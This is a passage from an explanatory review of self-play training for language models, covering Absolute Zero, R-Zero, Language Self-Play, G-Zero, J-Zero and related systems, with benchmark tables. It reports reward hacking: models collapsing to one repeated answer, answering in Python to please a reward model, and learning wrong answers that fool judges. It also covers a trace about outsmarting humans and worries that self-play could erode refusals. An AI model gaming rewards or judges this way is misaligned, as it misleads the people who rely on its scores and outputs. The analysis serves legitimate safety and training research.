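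Other findings suggest that the proposer also helps the solver. The proposer gets no reward for a puzzle that the solver never gets right, so including a hint can increase its reward. When the team deleted comments and other explanatory text from the proposed programs, performance dropped significantly. They suggest that this text contained hints that made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. Some programs also contained variables that gave away the answer. Training a proposer purely to defeat the solver would not reward either kind of help.

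On this evidence, the echo explanation best fits what the model wrote, and the reward may have strengthened the echo by an unknown amount. The published material gives little reason to think the model had a goal of beating humans, but that judgement rests on one trace, and the other instances might look different.

### How far to trust the reasoning text

A stated aim matters less if a model's reasoning has little to do with its answer. In some of the paper's other traces, the reasoning and the answer differ greatly.

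One comes from the same Llama model, which had to predict the output of a short function that checks whether a word begins with "code", given the input "cookie". The model invented a value for one variable, decided that "cookie" begins with "code", and concluded that the check would succeed. But it then gave the correct answer, False. This looks like a lucky guess between two options, though Zhao and colleagues present it as an example of clear state-tracking, meaning that the model follows how a program's variables change.

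In an induction example, the program had to sort a list and multiply each number by a weight based on its position. The model used the wrong weights, got 10 where the interpreter had recorded 20, and suggested that the recorded outputs might be wrong. It then wrote a correct program, but checked it using another set of wrong weights that happened to give 20. The interpreter checks only the final answer, so the faulty reasoning in both examples earned the full reward. Similarly, the Llama model's sentence about outsmarting humans may have had little influence on the function it wrote next.

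Besides trial and error in abduction tasks, Zhao and colleagues report several habits that are more useful or merely odd:

- Written plans. When writing code, the model often puts a plan in the comments. One program by the 14B coder model has seven numbered comments, each describing the lines below it. The team saw a resemblance to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 671B model for mathematical proofs.
- Longer traces. Responses grew during training, most of all in abduction, which the team attributes to trial and error. Deduction and induction responses grew only modestly.
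- Mixed languages. In one deduction trace, the model reasons in English but adds a remark in Chinese about avoiding duplicate and reversed pairs.

Self-play may have strengthened these habits, but it probably didn't create all of them. Programmers often explain their code in comments, so the models would have seen many examples in pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without self-play, also mixed Chinese and English. Neither system's reward depended on readable reasoning.

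### Ring-Zero, a comparison without self-play

If self-play causes strange remarks about feelings or rivals, such remarks should be rare in models that train on ordinary question sets. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on ordinary questions. A team from Renmin University of China and the technology company Ant Group applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters.

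Ring-Zero trained on a fixed dataset of questions, with no proposer. The model attempted each question 16 times, and a checker compared its answers with reference answers. The checker used simple rules for the early questions and another language model for the harder, later ones. Tang and colleagues describe the training as free of "human-annotated data", but as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this means only that it used no human-written worked solutions. They don't identify who wrote the questions and reference answers. The model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME competition after the first stage of training and 92.5% after a later stage.

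Its traces contain a good deal of human-sounding commentary. The model calls a mistake a "brain fart", swears when it notices an error, decides to "wing it" when a problem is unclear, and congratulates itself with "genius" or "nailed it". Tang and colleagues call this anthropomorphism and suspect that the phrases are "corpus-induced artifacts" from internet forums and other records of people thinking aloud in the pretraining data. Elsewhere in the paper, they list anthropomorphism among the "optimal mathematical solutions" that the model arrived at through training. The forum explanation is more convincing, because the reward gave no credit for swearing or self-praise. Some of these phrases may still be useful if they prompt the model to fix a mistake.

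The other habit, which Tang and colleagues call "context anxiety", is more clearly linked to the reward. As a response nears its length limit, the model stops reasoning and guesses. In one example, it has to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal. It mentions the time it has "invested", guesses 20, and cites in support a similar problem that it appears to have made up. The correct answer is 110. Each triangle is formed by the diagonal, one of the 11 horizontal lines and one of the 11 vertical lines. That gives 121 combinations, but in 11 of them the three lines meet at a point and form no triangle.

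The training rules are enough to explain why the model learned to guess, without assuming that it felt anxious. It earned one point for a properly formatted response and another for a correct answer. A complete response with a wrong guess therefore earned one point, while an unfinished response earned nothing.

Ring-Zero therefore offers some support for both the echo explanation and the reward explanation. Boastful and emotional language appeared without an opponent or a prompt about intelligence tests, so it doesn't require self-play. Context anxiety shows that a reward can produce behaviour that resembles a human attitude. But Tang and colleagues print selected examples without giving rates or comparing them with the starting model, and none of their examples is about beating humans.

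In the first stage of Ring-Zero's training, longer responses had more influence on the updates, and the model's answers kept growing even on easy questions it already solved. When the team gave every response equal weight in a smaller model, length stayed flat. The formula Zhao and colleagues published for Absolute Zero also corrects for length, so this bias is less likely to explain why its abduction traces grew, and trial and error remains a reasonable explanation.

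### Reactions online

Most of the online discussion was about models that set their own tasks, and little of it analyzed the trace. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user named alapmi quoted the trace and asked what it meant for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Alapmi argued that training with human or AI feedback usually assumes a fixed environment in which developers can adjust the rewards, but in Absolute Zero the model creates the tasks itself. The user asked whether existing safety proposals could handle this or whether the part of the model that proposes tasks needed new constraints to keep it open to correction.

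A thread on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, opened with the same question. One commenter described how a proposer could cause harm without any hostile aim. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The commenter worried that the proposer might find tasks that are hard only because the solver objects to them, perhaps tasks that seem to involve hacking. The solver would then learn to overcome its objections, and the change might spread to other behaviour.

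Absolute Zero's reward formula would allow this. If the solver refused a task seven times and solved it once, the proposer would earn the maximum reward of 0.875. This is less likely with the models that Zhao and colleagues used, because base models have no refusal training and puzzles about lists and strings contain little that a model would refuse. The risk would be greater for an instruction-tuned model with a wider range of tasks.

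Another commenter objected to giving an AI so much control over its training. Someone replied that the real problem was learning from a reward signal instead of human data, and that all current reinforcement learning makes models less aligned by default. They agreed that a model can exploit a reward signal, and thought this was probably the most dangerous difference from learning on human data. If that is right, replacing self-set tasks with human-written ones would not remove the main risk. Ring-Zero's guessing is a mild example of this exploitation, since the model learned to collect points for format on a fixed set of questions.

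Another comment questioned whether self-set tasks matter much. A different research team had come close to the results of training on thousands of questions by repeating just one or two. If this holds more widely, developers may have little reason to let models write huge numbers of new tasks, though the commenter thought tasks generated for a particular purpose could still be valuable.

The method was also suggested as a way to improve alignment. Absolute Zero turns what a model already knows about code into a training signal, and a similar loop might do the same with what it knows about human preferences. This would partly avoid a dilemma in the Chinese blog post, whose author thought human feedback could reduce the danger but would bring back the human data that Absolute Zero was meant to do without. The LessWrong commenter cautioned that nobody knows where human feedback is essential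 or what kind of moral reflection leads to good outcomes.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different results in experiments that would be fairly easy to run. The experiments could count any trace that mentions defeating, fooling or being superior to people.

| Test | A goal of beating humans | An echo of the prompt | A framing strengthened by the reward |
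|---|---|---|---|
| Same proposer prompts before and after training | More such traces after training | Similar rates | More such traces after training |
| Traces from the solver role | Some such traces | Few or none | Few or none |
| Trained model with a neutral proposer prompt | They continue | They mostly disappear | Some remain |
| Questions unrelated to puzzles | Similar aims appear | No change | Little or no change |

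Researchers comparing the model before and after training should show both versions the same example programs. The examples change during a run, and their effect could be mistaken for a change in the model. The neutral prompt could ask for a function and an input without mentioning a test subject or an I.Q. test.

Retraining would give a clearer answer about the reward. Researchers could do one run with the original prompt and an untrained proposer, as Zhao and colleagues did in an ablation, and another with a neutral prompt and the proposer trained as usual. If talk of outsmarting people became more common only when the proposer received rewards, the reward would be the likely cause. If it appeared only with the original prompt, the prompt's wording would matter more.

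These tests need many samples if the traces are rare. At a rate of one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such trace, and more to compare two rates reliably. That is manageable for the 8B model, which produced far more text than this during training.

Searching the training logs might answer some of these questions without new runs. Zhao and colleagues announced that they were releasing their code, models and logs. If the logs include the Llama model's full responses, anyone could count the troubling traces by role and training step, and check what reward each earned. No one appears to have published such a count or run the other tests in the table on these models. Researchers have sent models harmful requests and measured a decline in safety after self-play, but those tests don't show how often a proposer writes about outsmarting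 people or why.

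## R-Zero: majority vote in place of an answer key

Absolute Zero could always run a program to find the right answer. A mathematics problem in words has no such program, and if nobody has solved it, there is no answer key. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on problems like this by treating the solver's most common answer as correct. Scores on mathematics benchmarks rose for three iterations, even as a growing share of the answers used for training was wrong, then fell in the fourth.

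### One iteration

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same base model. One becomes the proposer, which the paper calls the Challenger, and the other becomes the solver. Each has its own weights from then on, whereas Absolute Zero used one model for both roles. An iteration has three stages:

1. The proposer trains for five updates while the solver's weights stay fixed. It writes questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and the proposer's reward depends on how far the answers agree.
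2. The proposer writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. A question goes into the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match its pseudo-label.
3. The solver trains on those questions for 15 updates while the proposer's weights stay fixed. An answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.

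People still wrote the proposer's prompt. They described the model as an "expert competition-math problem setter" and requested a problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Absolute Zero's prompt did not mention human test-takers. Huang and colleagues analysed scores and labels but not the wording of the proposer's reasoning, so their results don't show whether R-Zero's prompt also led to talk of outsmarting people.

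The proposer's reward for a correctly formatted question is

max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − c/B)

where p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, B is the number of questions in the batch, and c is the number of questions in the same group of near-copies. The first part of the formula peaks at 1 when half the answers agree. The last part is the repetition penalty. In a batch of 128 questions, each of 32 near-copies would lose 0.25. The system finds near-copies by comparing overlapping words and phrases within a single batch, so the proposer can still reuse an idea in new words or return to it in a later batch.

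To justify the peak at one half, Huang and colleagues cite a result that the distance between the current solver and the best possible one is at least proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. In R-Zero, however, p measures agreement among the solver's answers, which can differ from the chance that they are correct. If the solver can only guess at a yes-or-no question, the proposer still receives an average reward of about 0.75, and the question passes the filter about nine times in ten, even though its pseudo-label is correct only half the time.

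### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the proposer asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, but 10 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 60. A solver that forgets to subtract the overlap gets 70. The ten answers might split in either of these ways:

| Ten answers | Pseudo-label | Agreement | Proposer's reward before the penalty |
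|---|---|---|---|
| 60 six times, 70 three times, 50 once | 60 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 70 five times, 60 four times, 50 once | 70 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The question passes the filter in both cases, and the proposer earns more when the majority is wrong.

During training, the solver makes five new attempts at each question. If the pseudo-label is 70 and three of the five attempts give 70, those three get an advantage of about +0.82 and the two correct attempts get about −1.22. The update makes the solver less likely to subtract the overlap. This mistake could spread to similar problems, because the update changes how the solver counts and not just its answer to this question.

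Voting still works well in many cases, because correct attempts all reach the same answer, while wrong attempts often reach different ones. A solver that is right only 40% of the time will usually produce the right pseudo-label if its errors are all different. Voting fails when many attempts make the same mistake.

### Gains on benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested two Qwen3 base models and two OctoThinker models, which other researchers had made by further pretraining Llama-3.1 models. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. The "untrained proposer" column gives the scores of a solver trained on questions from a proposer that had received no rewards.

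| Model | Start | Untrained proposer | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 5.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.3 | 2.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 | 2.1 |

Most of the Qwen models' improvement came in the first iteration. Training the proposer mattered more in R-Zero than in Absolute Zero. With an untrained proposer, Absolute Zero still achieved about four-fifths of its gain, while R-Zero achieved about a quarter with the 4B Qwen model and half with the 8B one. The OctoThinker models improved much less than the Qwen models, which fits the earlier evidence that Qwen models improve unusually easily.

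Two later papers trained R-Zero again and got different results on individual benchmarks. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shares several authors with the original paper. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes from the Chinese company Meituan and several universities. The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores before and after R-Zero. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and the other four benchmarks are mathematics.

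| Benchmark | Huang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 45.7 → 57.3 | 47.5 → 48.2 | 47.7 → 47.8 |
| Minerva | 38.2 → 52.9 | 42.3 → 51.2 | 41.5 → 50.4 |
| MATH-500 | 68.2 → 79.6 | 68.2 → 74.8 | 68.4 → 74.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.8 → 92.1 | 72.6 → 90.6 | 72.4 → 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.4 → 51.5 | 51.6 → 54.2 | 51.4 → 53.9 |

The starting model is the same in all three columns, so the 14-point difference in its MMLU-Pro score must come from how the researchers tested it. With the higher starting score, the gain on MMLU-Pro shrinks from 14 points to about 2.5. The gain on AMC almost disappears. On GSM8K, the reruns show a larger gain than the original because their starting score is lower. Scores on Minerva and MATH-500 rose by at least six points in every test, which is the best evidence that R-Zero helped.

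Voting, as used in R-Zero, was not clearly worse than running code, as Absolute Zero does. Yu and colleagues list R-Zero at 53.7 and Absolute Zero at 52.8 across nine benchmarks for the 8B Qwen model. They took the Absolute Zero score from another paper, so this small difference means little.

### How the labels got worse

To check the pseudo-labels, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each iteration and compared the labels with answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that they assumed was always right. By that standard, 79% of the labels were correct in the first iteration, 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

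The questions got harder over the same period, at least for the solver from the first iteration, which answered 59% of the first set correctly and 47% of the third. The trend was less clear for the original base model, which scored 48%, 52.5% and 44% on the three sets.

The solver can learn only if the vote is more accurate than its typical single answer. In the first iteration, the base model got 48% of the questions right with one answer each, and the labels were 31 points more accurate. At the start of the third iteration, the solver scored 45%, and the labels were only 18 points more accurate. The filter also removes questions on which eight or more answers agree, which probably have the most reliable labels, but without it the 4B model's average score outside mathematics fell by about six points.

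The team also ran the 4B model for a fourth iteration and tried a version in which one model plays both roles. This time they used reference answers from Google's Gemini, and the measured label accuracy was lower than it had been with GPT-4o's answers.

| Solver updates | Two models: score | Two models: correct labels | One model: score | One model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
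| 30 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 45 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 60 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

With two models, the score peaked after the third iteration and then fell 2.6 points, though it stayed above the starting score of 42.6. With one model, it peaked after the first iteration and then fell steadily. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. In Absolute Zero, the interpreter can mark an answer wrong even when the model is confident in it.

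Wrong labels may have contributed to the decline, but they don't explain when it began. The 4B model performed best when fewer than half of its labels were correct, while a 0.6B model began to decline when about 71% were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest a more basic problem, that training only on a model's own output can reduce variety and amplify the model's biases. Their measurements can't separate these possible causes, which would take controlled experiments on collapse.

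### Agreement without correctness

R-Zero changes the questions and the labels at the same time. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, kept the questions fixed, which makes the effect of voting easier to see. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems written by people but hid the answers. The model answered each problem 32 times and received a reward for every answer that matched the majority.

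At first this worked about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the real answers. On two of the three training sets, the two methods reached the same peak score on new problems. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the score rose for about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while training with the real answers kept improving the model.

At the moment of collapse, the reward jumped because the model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. If a model answers 7 to everything, all 32 answers agree and each gets the full reward, even though 7 is almost always wrong. The formula rewards agreement and ignores the problem itself, so this is one of the best possible strategies. It is a clear case of reward hacking, and it didn't require the model to have a goal of deceiving anyone. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues,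 in *Co-rewarding*, use the term "self-consistent illusion" for the false confidence that this kind of training can create.

R-Zero has some protection against a solver that gives the same answer to every question. All ten attempts at each question would agree, so the proposer would get no reward and the filter would reject every question. But the filter can't detect a mistake that about half the attempts share. R-Zero is therefore more exposed to errors building up gradually than to a sudden switch to one answer.

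Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to prevent the collapse:

- Stopping early. A validation set with real answers, just 1% of DAPO, was enough to find the point at which the model was at its best.
- Fixing the labels. Pseudo-labels from the starting model, which never changed during training, kept training stable and gave similar scores.
- Using easier problems. Training on the easiest third of DAPO greatly delayed the collapse, even when the team picked those problems by the model's own agreement.

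The last remedy is hard to combine with R-Zero, because the proposer gets no reward for questions on which the solver's answers all agree. This steers training away from the questions where majority voting is most reliable, though the solver would also learn less from easy questions.

### Repairs that bring in outside information

Later systems kept the proposer and solver but added a source of information beyond the solver's own votes.

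Yu and colleagues' R-Few adds questions and answers from people. It uses either 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of about 232,000 examples collected from the web. The proposer's prompt contains between zero and five of these examples, chosen at random, for it to imitate. When there are none, the proposer works as it does in R-Zero. The solver trains on the human and generated questions that it gets right in 30% to 70% of its attempts, with extra weight on the human ones.

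The 5% of WebInstruct that Yu and colleagues call minimal supervision is about 11,600 examples, more than the 8,500 human-written problems that *SimpleRL-Zoo* used for ordinary reinforcement learning. The term better fits the 1% version, which used about 2,300 examples and still beat R-Zero by 1.7 points with the 4B model and 1.4 with the 8B model.

*Agent0* (2025) starts with two agents from the same Qwen3 base model. One sets tasks and the other carries them out, and the second can use tools over several steps of reasoning. The outside information comes from what the tools return. *Agent0* describes the system as working without external data, which is true of its training questions, though the tools are software that people wrote. A tool can correct an arithmetic slip, but if every attempt sets up a problem in the same wrong way, the tool will return the same wrong number each time.

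*SPICE* (2025) brings back an answer key by taking it from documents. The proposer reads a passage from a large collection of web text and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. This helps with two weaknesses of a closed loop. A model can generate false facts, and the proposer's questions are limited to what the model has already learned. With the documents, the proposer can write questions about material that is new to both copies of the model.

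As Yu and colleagues give the formula, a valid question in SPICE earns

exp(−(V − 0.25)² / 0.02)

where V is the variance of the solver's results. For answers that are simply right or wrong, V is p(1 − p), so the reward is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time, about 0.82 at one success in four and about 0.04 when it always or never succeeds. The preference for medium difficulty is the same as in R-Zero, but success now means matching the document, not the other attempts. The price is a dependence on text that mostly comes from people. The proposer can also misread a passage, in which case the answer key is wrong too.

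DiagEvo, a system that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2026, keeps the majority vote but also looks for patterns in the solver's mistakes. A separate model, the diagnostician, compares an attempt that matched the majority answer with one that didn't, and finds the first step where their reasoning differs. It records a general cause of the error, and the proposer writes new questions that target the most frequent causes.

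In one example, the solver was given log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Two attempts reached x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one applied the condition x > 5, which rules out the smaller solution. The diagnostician recorded the missing check as the cause of the error, and the proposer later set different problems that required the same check. Once average agreement on such problems reached 70%, the system marked that cause as mastered.

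This diagnosis depends on the vote being right. If most attempts had skipped the check, the diagnostician would have treated the careful attempt as the failure. DiagEvo reduces this risk with a second filter, which requires the leading answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. In the example about multiples of 2 and 5, the correct 6–3 vote would pass and the wrong 5–4 vote would fail, but a wrong 6–3 vote would also pass.

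Wei and colleagues measured the effect on 200 questions with human-checked reference answers. With only voting and a filter like R-Zero's, label accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. Adding the memory of error causes raised accuracy on the same fifth-round questions to 72%, and adding the second filter as well raised it to 75%. The repair gave the 8B model a higher and later peak in its mathematics average but didn't prevent a decline. The average rose for five rounds to 72.3, then slipped to 71.4 by the seventh. Without the memory, it peaked at 69.5 in the third round and ended at 68.0.

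DiagEvo trains on no outside questions, but it does get outside help. The diagnostician is an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model, so the data used to train Qwen3 enters the loop indirectly. A second outside model finds similar entries in the memory. The team also used 600 questions with known answers to tune the settings and choose the best checkpoint, which let them stop before the decline, much as the small validation set did for Shafayat and colleagues.

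The table gives averages over nine benchmarks for the 8B Qwen model. Neither paper tested Agent0.

| System | Yu and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| R-Zero | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| SPICE | 55.4 | 53.9 |
| R-Few, 1% | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 56.7 | not included |
| DiagEvo, smallest diagnostician | not included | 57.4 |

Both papers copied their SPICE scores from other publications, and the two scores differ by 1.5 points. Many of the systems are about that far apart, so their ranking is uncertain. Wei and colleagues also took their R-Few score from elsewhere. The more reliable results come from comparisons in which one team trained both systems. In these, R-Few with 5% of the data beat R-Zero by 3.0 points, and DiagEvo beat it by 3.6. All of these benchmarks have short answers that a program or another model can compare with a key. Voting also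 needs answers that can match, so it is of little use for essays or conversation, where self-play systems use models as judges.

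## Language Self-Play and G-Zero: tasks with no checkable answer

For tasks such as writing a resignation email, the reward in self-play usually comes from a judge, a model that scores replies. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, Meta, 2025), one model wrote requests and answered them while a reward model scored the answers. Two systems from 2026, G-Zero and J-Zero, try to avoid the problems of a fixed judge.

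### A contest scored by a reward model

In Language Self-Play, the proposer and solver are one model with different prompts. The proposer's prompt asks for an input that should "stress-test the agent". The reward model, a network that predicts which replies people would prefer, gives each reply a score R. The solver's training raises this score and the proposer's training lowers it:

min over the proposer, max over the solver, of the average R(q, a)

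where q is the request and a is the reply. The game is zero-sum, because every point the solver gains is a point the proposer loses.

Suppose the replies to one request average 6 and the replies to another average 2, so the overall average is 4. A reply that scores 3 on the second request has an advantage of +1, because it is 1 above that request's average. The proposer's advantage is the overall average minus the request's average, so it gets −2 for the first request and +2 for the second.

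This rewards difficulty alone, so a string of nonsense could earn the highest reward. To prevent this, Kuba and colleagues rely partly on a drift penalty like the one in *Tulu 3*, which they apply to both roles. It sharply lowers the reward for text that the starting model would almost never write.

Even with the penalty, some runs degenerated into what the team calls "adversarial nonsense". With an earlier reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the solver began hacking the reward by answering most requests in Python, even when code was clearly no help. The team also noticed that higher rewards from that model did not lead to better benchmark scores.

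Their remedy was a second score, Q. The starting model, which stays frozen, reads each request and reply and gives one point for each of seven criteria they meet. Two criteria concern the request, such as whether it is clear and specific, and the other five concern the reply, including whether the user will probably like its "form and the style". The solver's reward is now R + Q, and the proposer's is the average Q minus the average R for its request. Nonsense is no longer a good strategy, because neither the request nor the replies can get many points. Kuba and colleagues report that with this score, training could continue "effectively, indefinitely".

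The new formula rewards the proposer most when the starting model rates the replies highly and the reward model rates them poorly. As a side effect, it pushes the proposer toward requests on which the two ratings differ. Some of these requests will expose a weakness in the solver, and others will reveal a mistake in one of the ratings.

The published examples become harder and then nearly impossible. After 500 iterations, the proposer generated a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ. After 1,000, it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a single scuba tank. The solver produced a warning that this might be impossible, then a neat design with headings and a parts list. Its reply also gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times that at sea level. The real figure is about 11 times, but the seven criteria don't cover whether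 a reply is true.

### Win rates against the starting model

The team tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, using the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. GPT-4o compared the trained model's replies with the starting model's on the 805 requests in AlpacaEval. The starting model wins, ties and loses against itself equally often, so the baseline win rate is about 33% rather than 50%. For comparison, the team also ran ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward model on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions.

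| Training | From the starting model | After training on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 40.9% | 40.9% (no further training) |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

Self-play from the starting model did about as well as training on Alpaca, and the differences in that column amount to only a few requests each. The quality score mattered more in the second column, where self-play improved results with the score and slightly worsened them without it. The quality score may not be the only reason the Python problem ended, because the team also changed the reward model, and the version without the score still improved on the starting model.

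The largest gain came on Vicuna, a set of 80 open-ended questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% in the second stage. On Koala, a set of typical chatbot queries, self-play made the model worse. Kuba and colleagues think this is because their method favours requests in a structured, orderly style. If so, training on the requests it wrote for itself made the model worse at answering some of the requests people write.

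### How self-training fools a judge

Reward hacking is hard to measure on open-ended tasks because there is no answer key to show when a high score is undeserved. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, therefore used school mathematics problems from GSM8K and hid the answer key from the judge. Because the dataset supplied the problems, there was no proposer. A 4B Qwen3 model answered each problem several times and judged its own answers. Training then made accepted answers more likely than rejected ones.

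After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate did not rise this way, so the judge's reward, not the training method, caused the rise. The model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right, and other judges accepted them too.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
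|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agree | 44% | 55% |

Training against a panel of three judges did not help. The panel's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge not used in training also accepted them more often.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer with little reasoning. The gap between the pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is usually right has less room to exploit the judge. With a full chain of thought, accuracy started at 84% and the gap was only about 9 points. With a Gemma model, the effect appeared in only three of five runs.

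The judge accepted 1% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before assessing the candidate's, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem and its answer can be matched against the candidate's, so it can't be used for tasks like writing a resignation email. Zhou leaves open-ended replies to future work.

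Judges of open-ended replies can also be unreliable. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine judging models on 150 comparisons involving bias towards length, formatting or a confident tone. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, where random guessing would get 50%. Giving the judges written criteria raised it to between 64% and 84%, which still leaves many errors for a solver to exploit.

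### G-Zero: rewarding a useful hint

G-Zero removes the judge from training. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, whose lead author also led R-Zero, train a proposer to write a request together with a hint. For the resignation email, the hint might be to open with thanks for specific experiences. The solver, a separate model, first answers without the hint. The system then measures how much less likely that answer would have been with the hint in the prompt:

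δ = average over the answer of [log P(token given the request) − log P(token given the request and the hint)]

where a token is a word or part of a word. If the hint tells the solver nothing new, δ is close to zero. If it would have led the solver to write something quite different, δ is large. A δ of 0.05, typical of the examples the team kept for training, means that each token becomes about 5% less likely on average.

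The proposer's reward is δ minus two penalties. The first subtracts 0.03 for every 100 characters a hint runs beyond 200, which stops the proposer from shifting the answer through length alone. The second, as in R-Zero, discourages near-copies.

Next, the solver answers the request again with the hint. Direct preference optimisation then trains the solver to make the hinted answer more likely and the original less likely when it sees only the request. The solver should therefore learn to apply the hint without seeing it. Training uses only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, because a hint with a very high δ may reveal the answer or push the solver too far from its normal output. The discarded half includes the pairs that earn the proposer its highest rewards.

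The design prevents the solver from exploiting a judge, and the signal can change as the solver improves. But δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, whether or not the answer gets better. A hint to write the resignation email in rhyme would probably score well. The main safeguard is the human-written proposer prompt, which calls for a hint that leads to "a noticeably better response" and gives two examples. Huang and colleagues also prove a performance guarantee for an idealised version, but the proof assumes that hinted answers are usually better.

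Their results after two rounds were mixed. AlpacaEval here compares a model's replies with GPT-4-Turbo's and adjusts for length, while IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B: start | R-Zero | G-Zero | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: start | R-Zero | G-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 24.1 | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| IFEval, strict | 43.1 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 58.4 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
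| AIME 2024 | 10.4 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 13.3 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

G-Zero improved Llama's conversation score but not Qwen's, and Qwen's biggest gain was in competition mathematics. Fewer than a fifth of the training requests involved mathematics or code, so Huang and colleagues conclude that habits learned from writing and advice requests carried over to mathematics. They may be right, but Qwen models also improve at mathematics when trained with useless rewards, and Llama's AIME scores barely changed.

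### J-Zero: training the judge as well

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge but trains it alongside the proposer and solver. The paper argues that a fixed judge eventually can't distinguish between the solver's replies, so its scores stop being a useful signal. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect without self-play. As models trained on writing and roleplay prompts, a fixed scorer gave their replies increasingly similar scores.

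J-Zero's judge gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, which is the solver's reward. For a properly formatted request, the proposer earns

max(0, 1 − average score − repetition penalty)

To keep hopeless requests out of the solver's training, the system selects those whose replies received the most varied scores.

The judge learns from pairs of replies in which one is supposed to be better. If it picked the winners itself, it could reinforce its own biases, so Chu and colleagues decide the order by how each reply was produced. In half the pairs, the solver's reply beats the proposer's reply to the same request, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other half, a reply assembled from the solver's answers to smaller subtasks beats its reply to the whole request. For each pair, training reduces

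−log σ(J(better reply) − J(worse reply))

where J is the judge's raw score and σ converts the difference into a probability. The loss falls as the judge rates the supposedly better reply further above the other.

These assumptions were not always right. When the team asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the replies, the solver's reply beat the proposer's in 88% of first-iteration pairs, but this later fell to about 66%. The assembled replies won 21% of their comparisons at first and between 70% and 80% later. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, only about 55% of the judge's first training labels matched Claude's choices.

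J-Zero still produced the highest averages. In this table, "checkable" covers mathematics, general reasoning and precise instructions, and "open-ended" covers conversation and creative writing.

| Model | Tasks | Start | R-Zero | G-Zero | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Checkable | 44.9 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Open-ended | 9.6 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Checkable | 50.7 | 55.0 | 53.1 | 58.6 |
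| Qwen3-8B | Open-ended | 13.2 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 23.4 |
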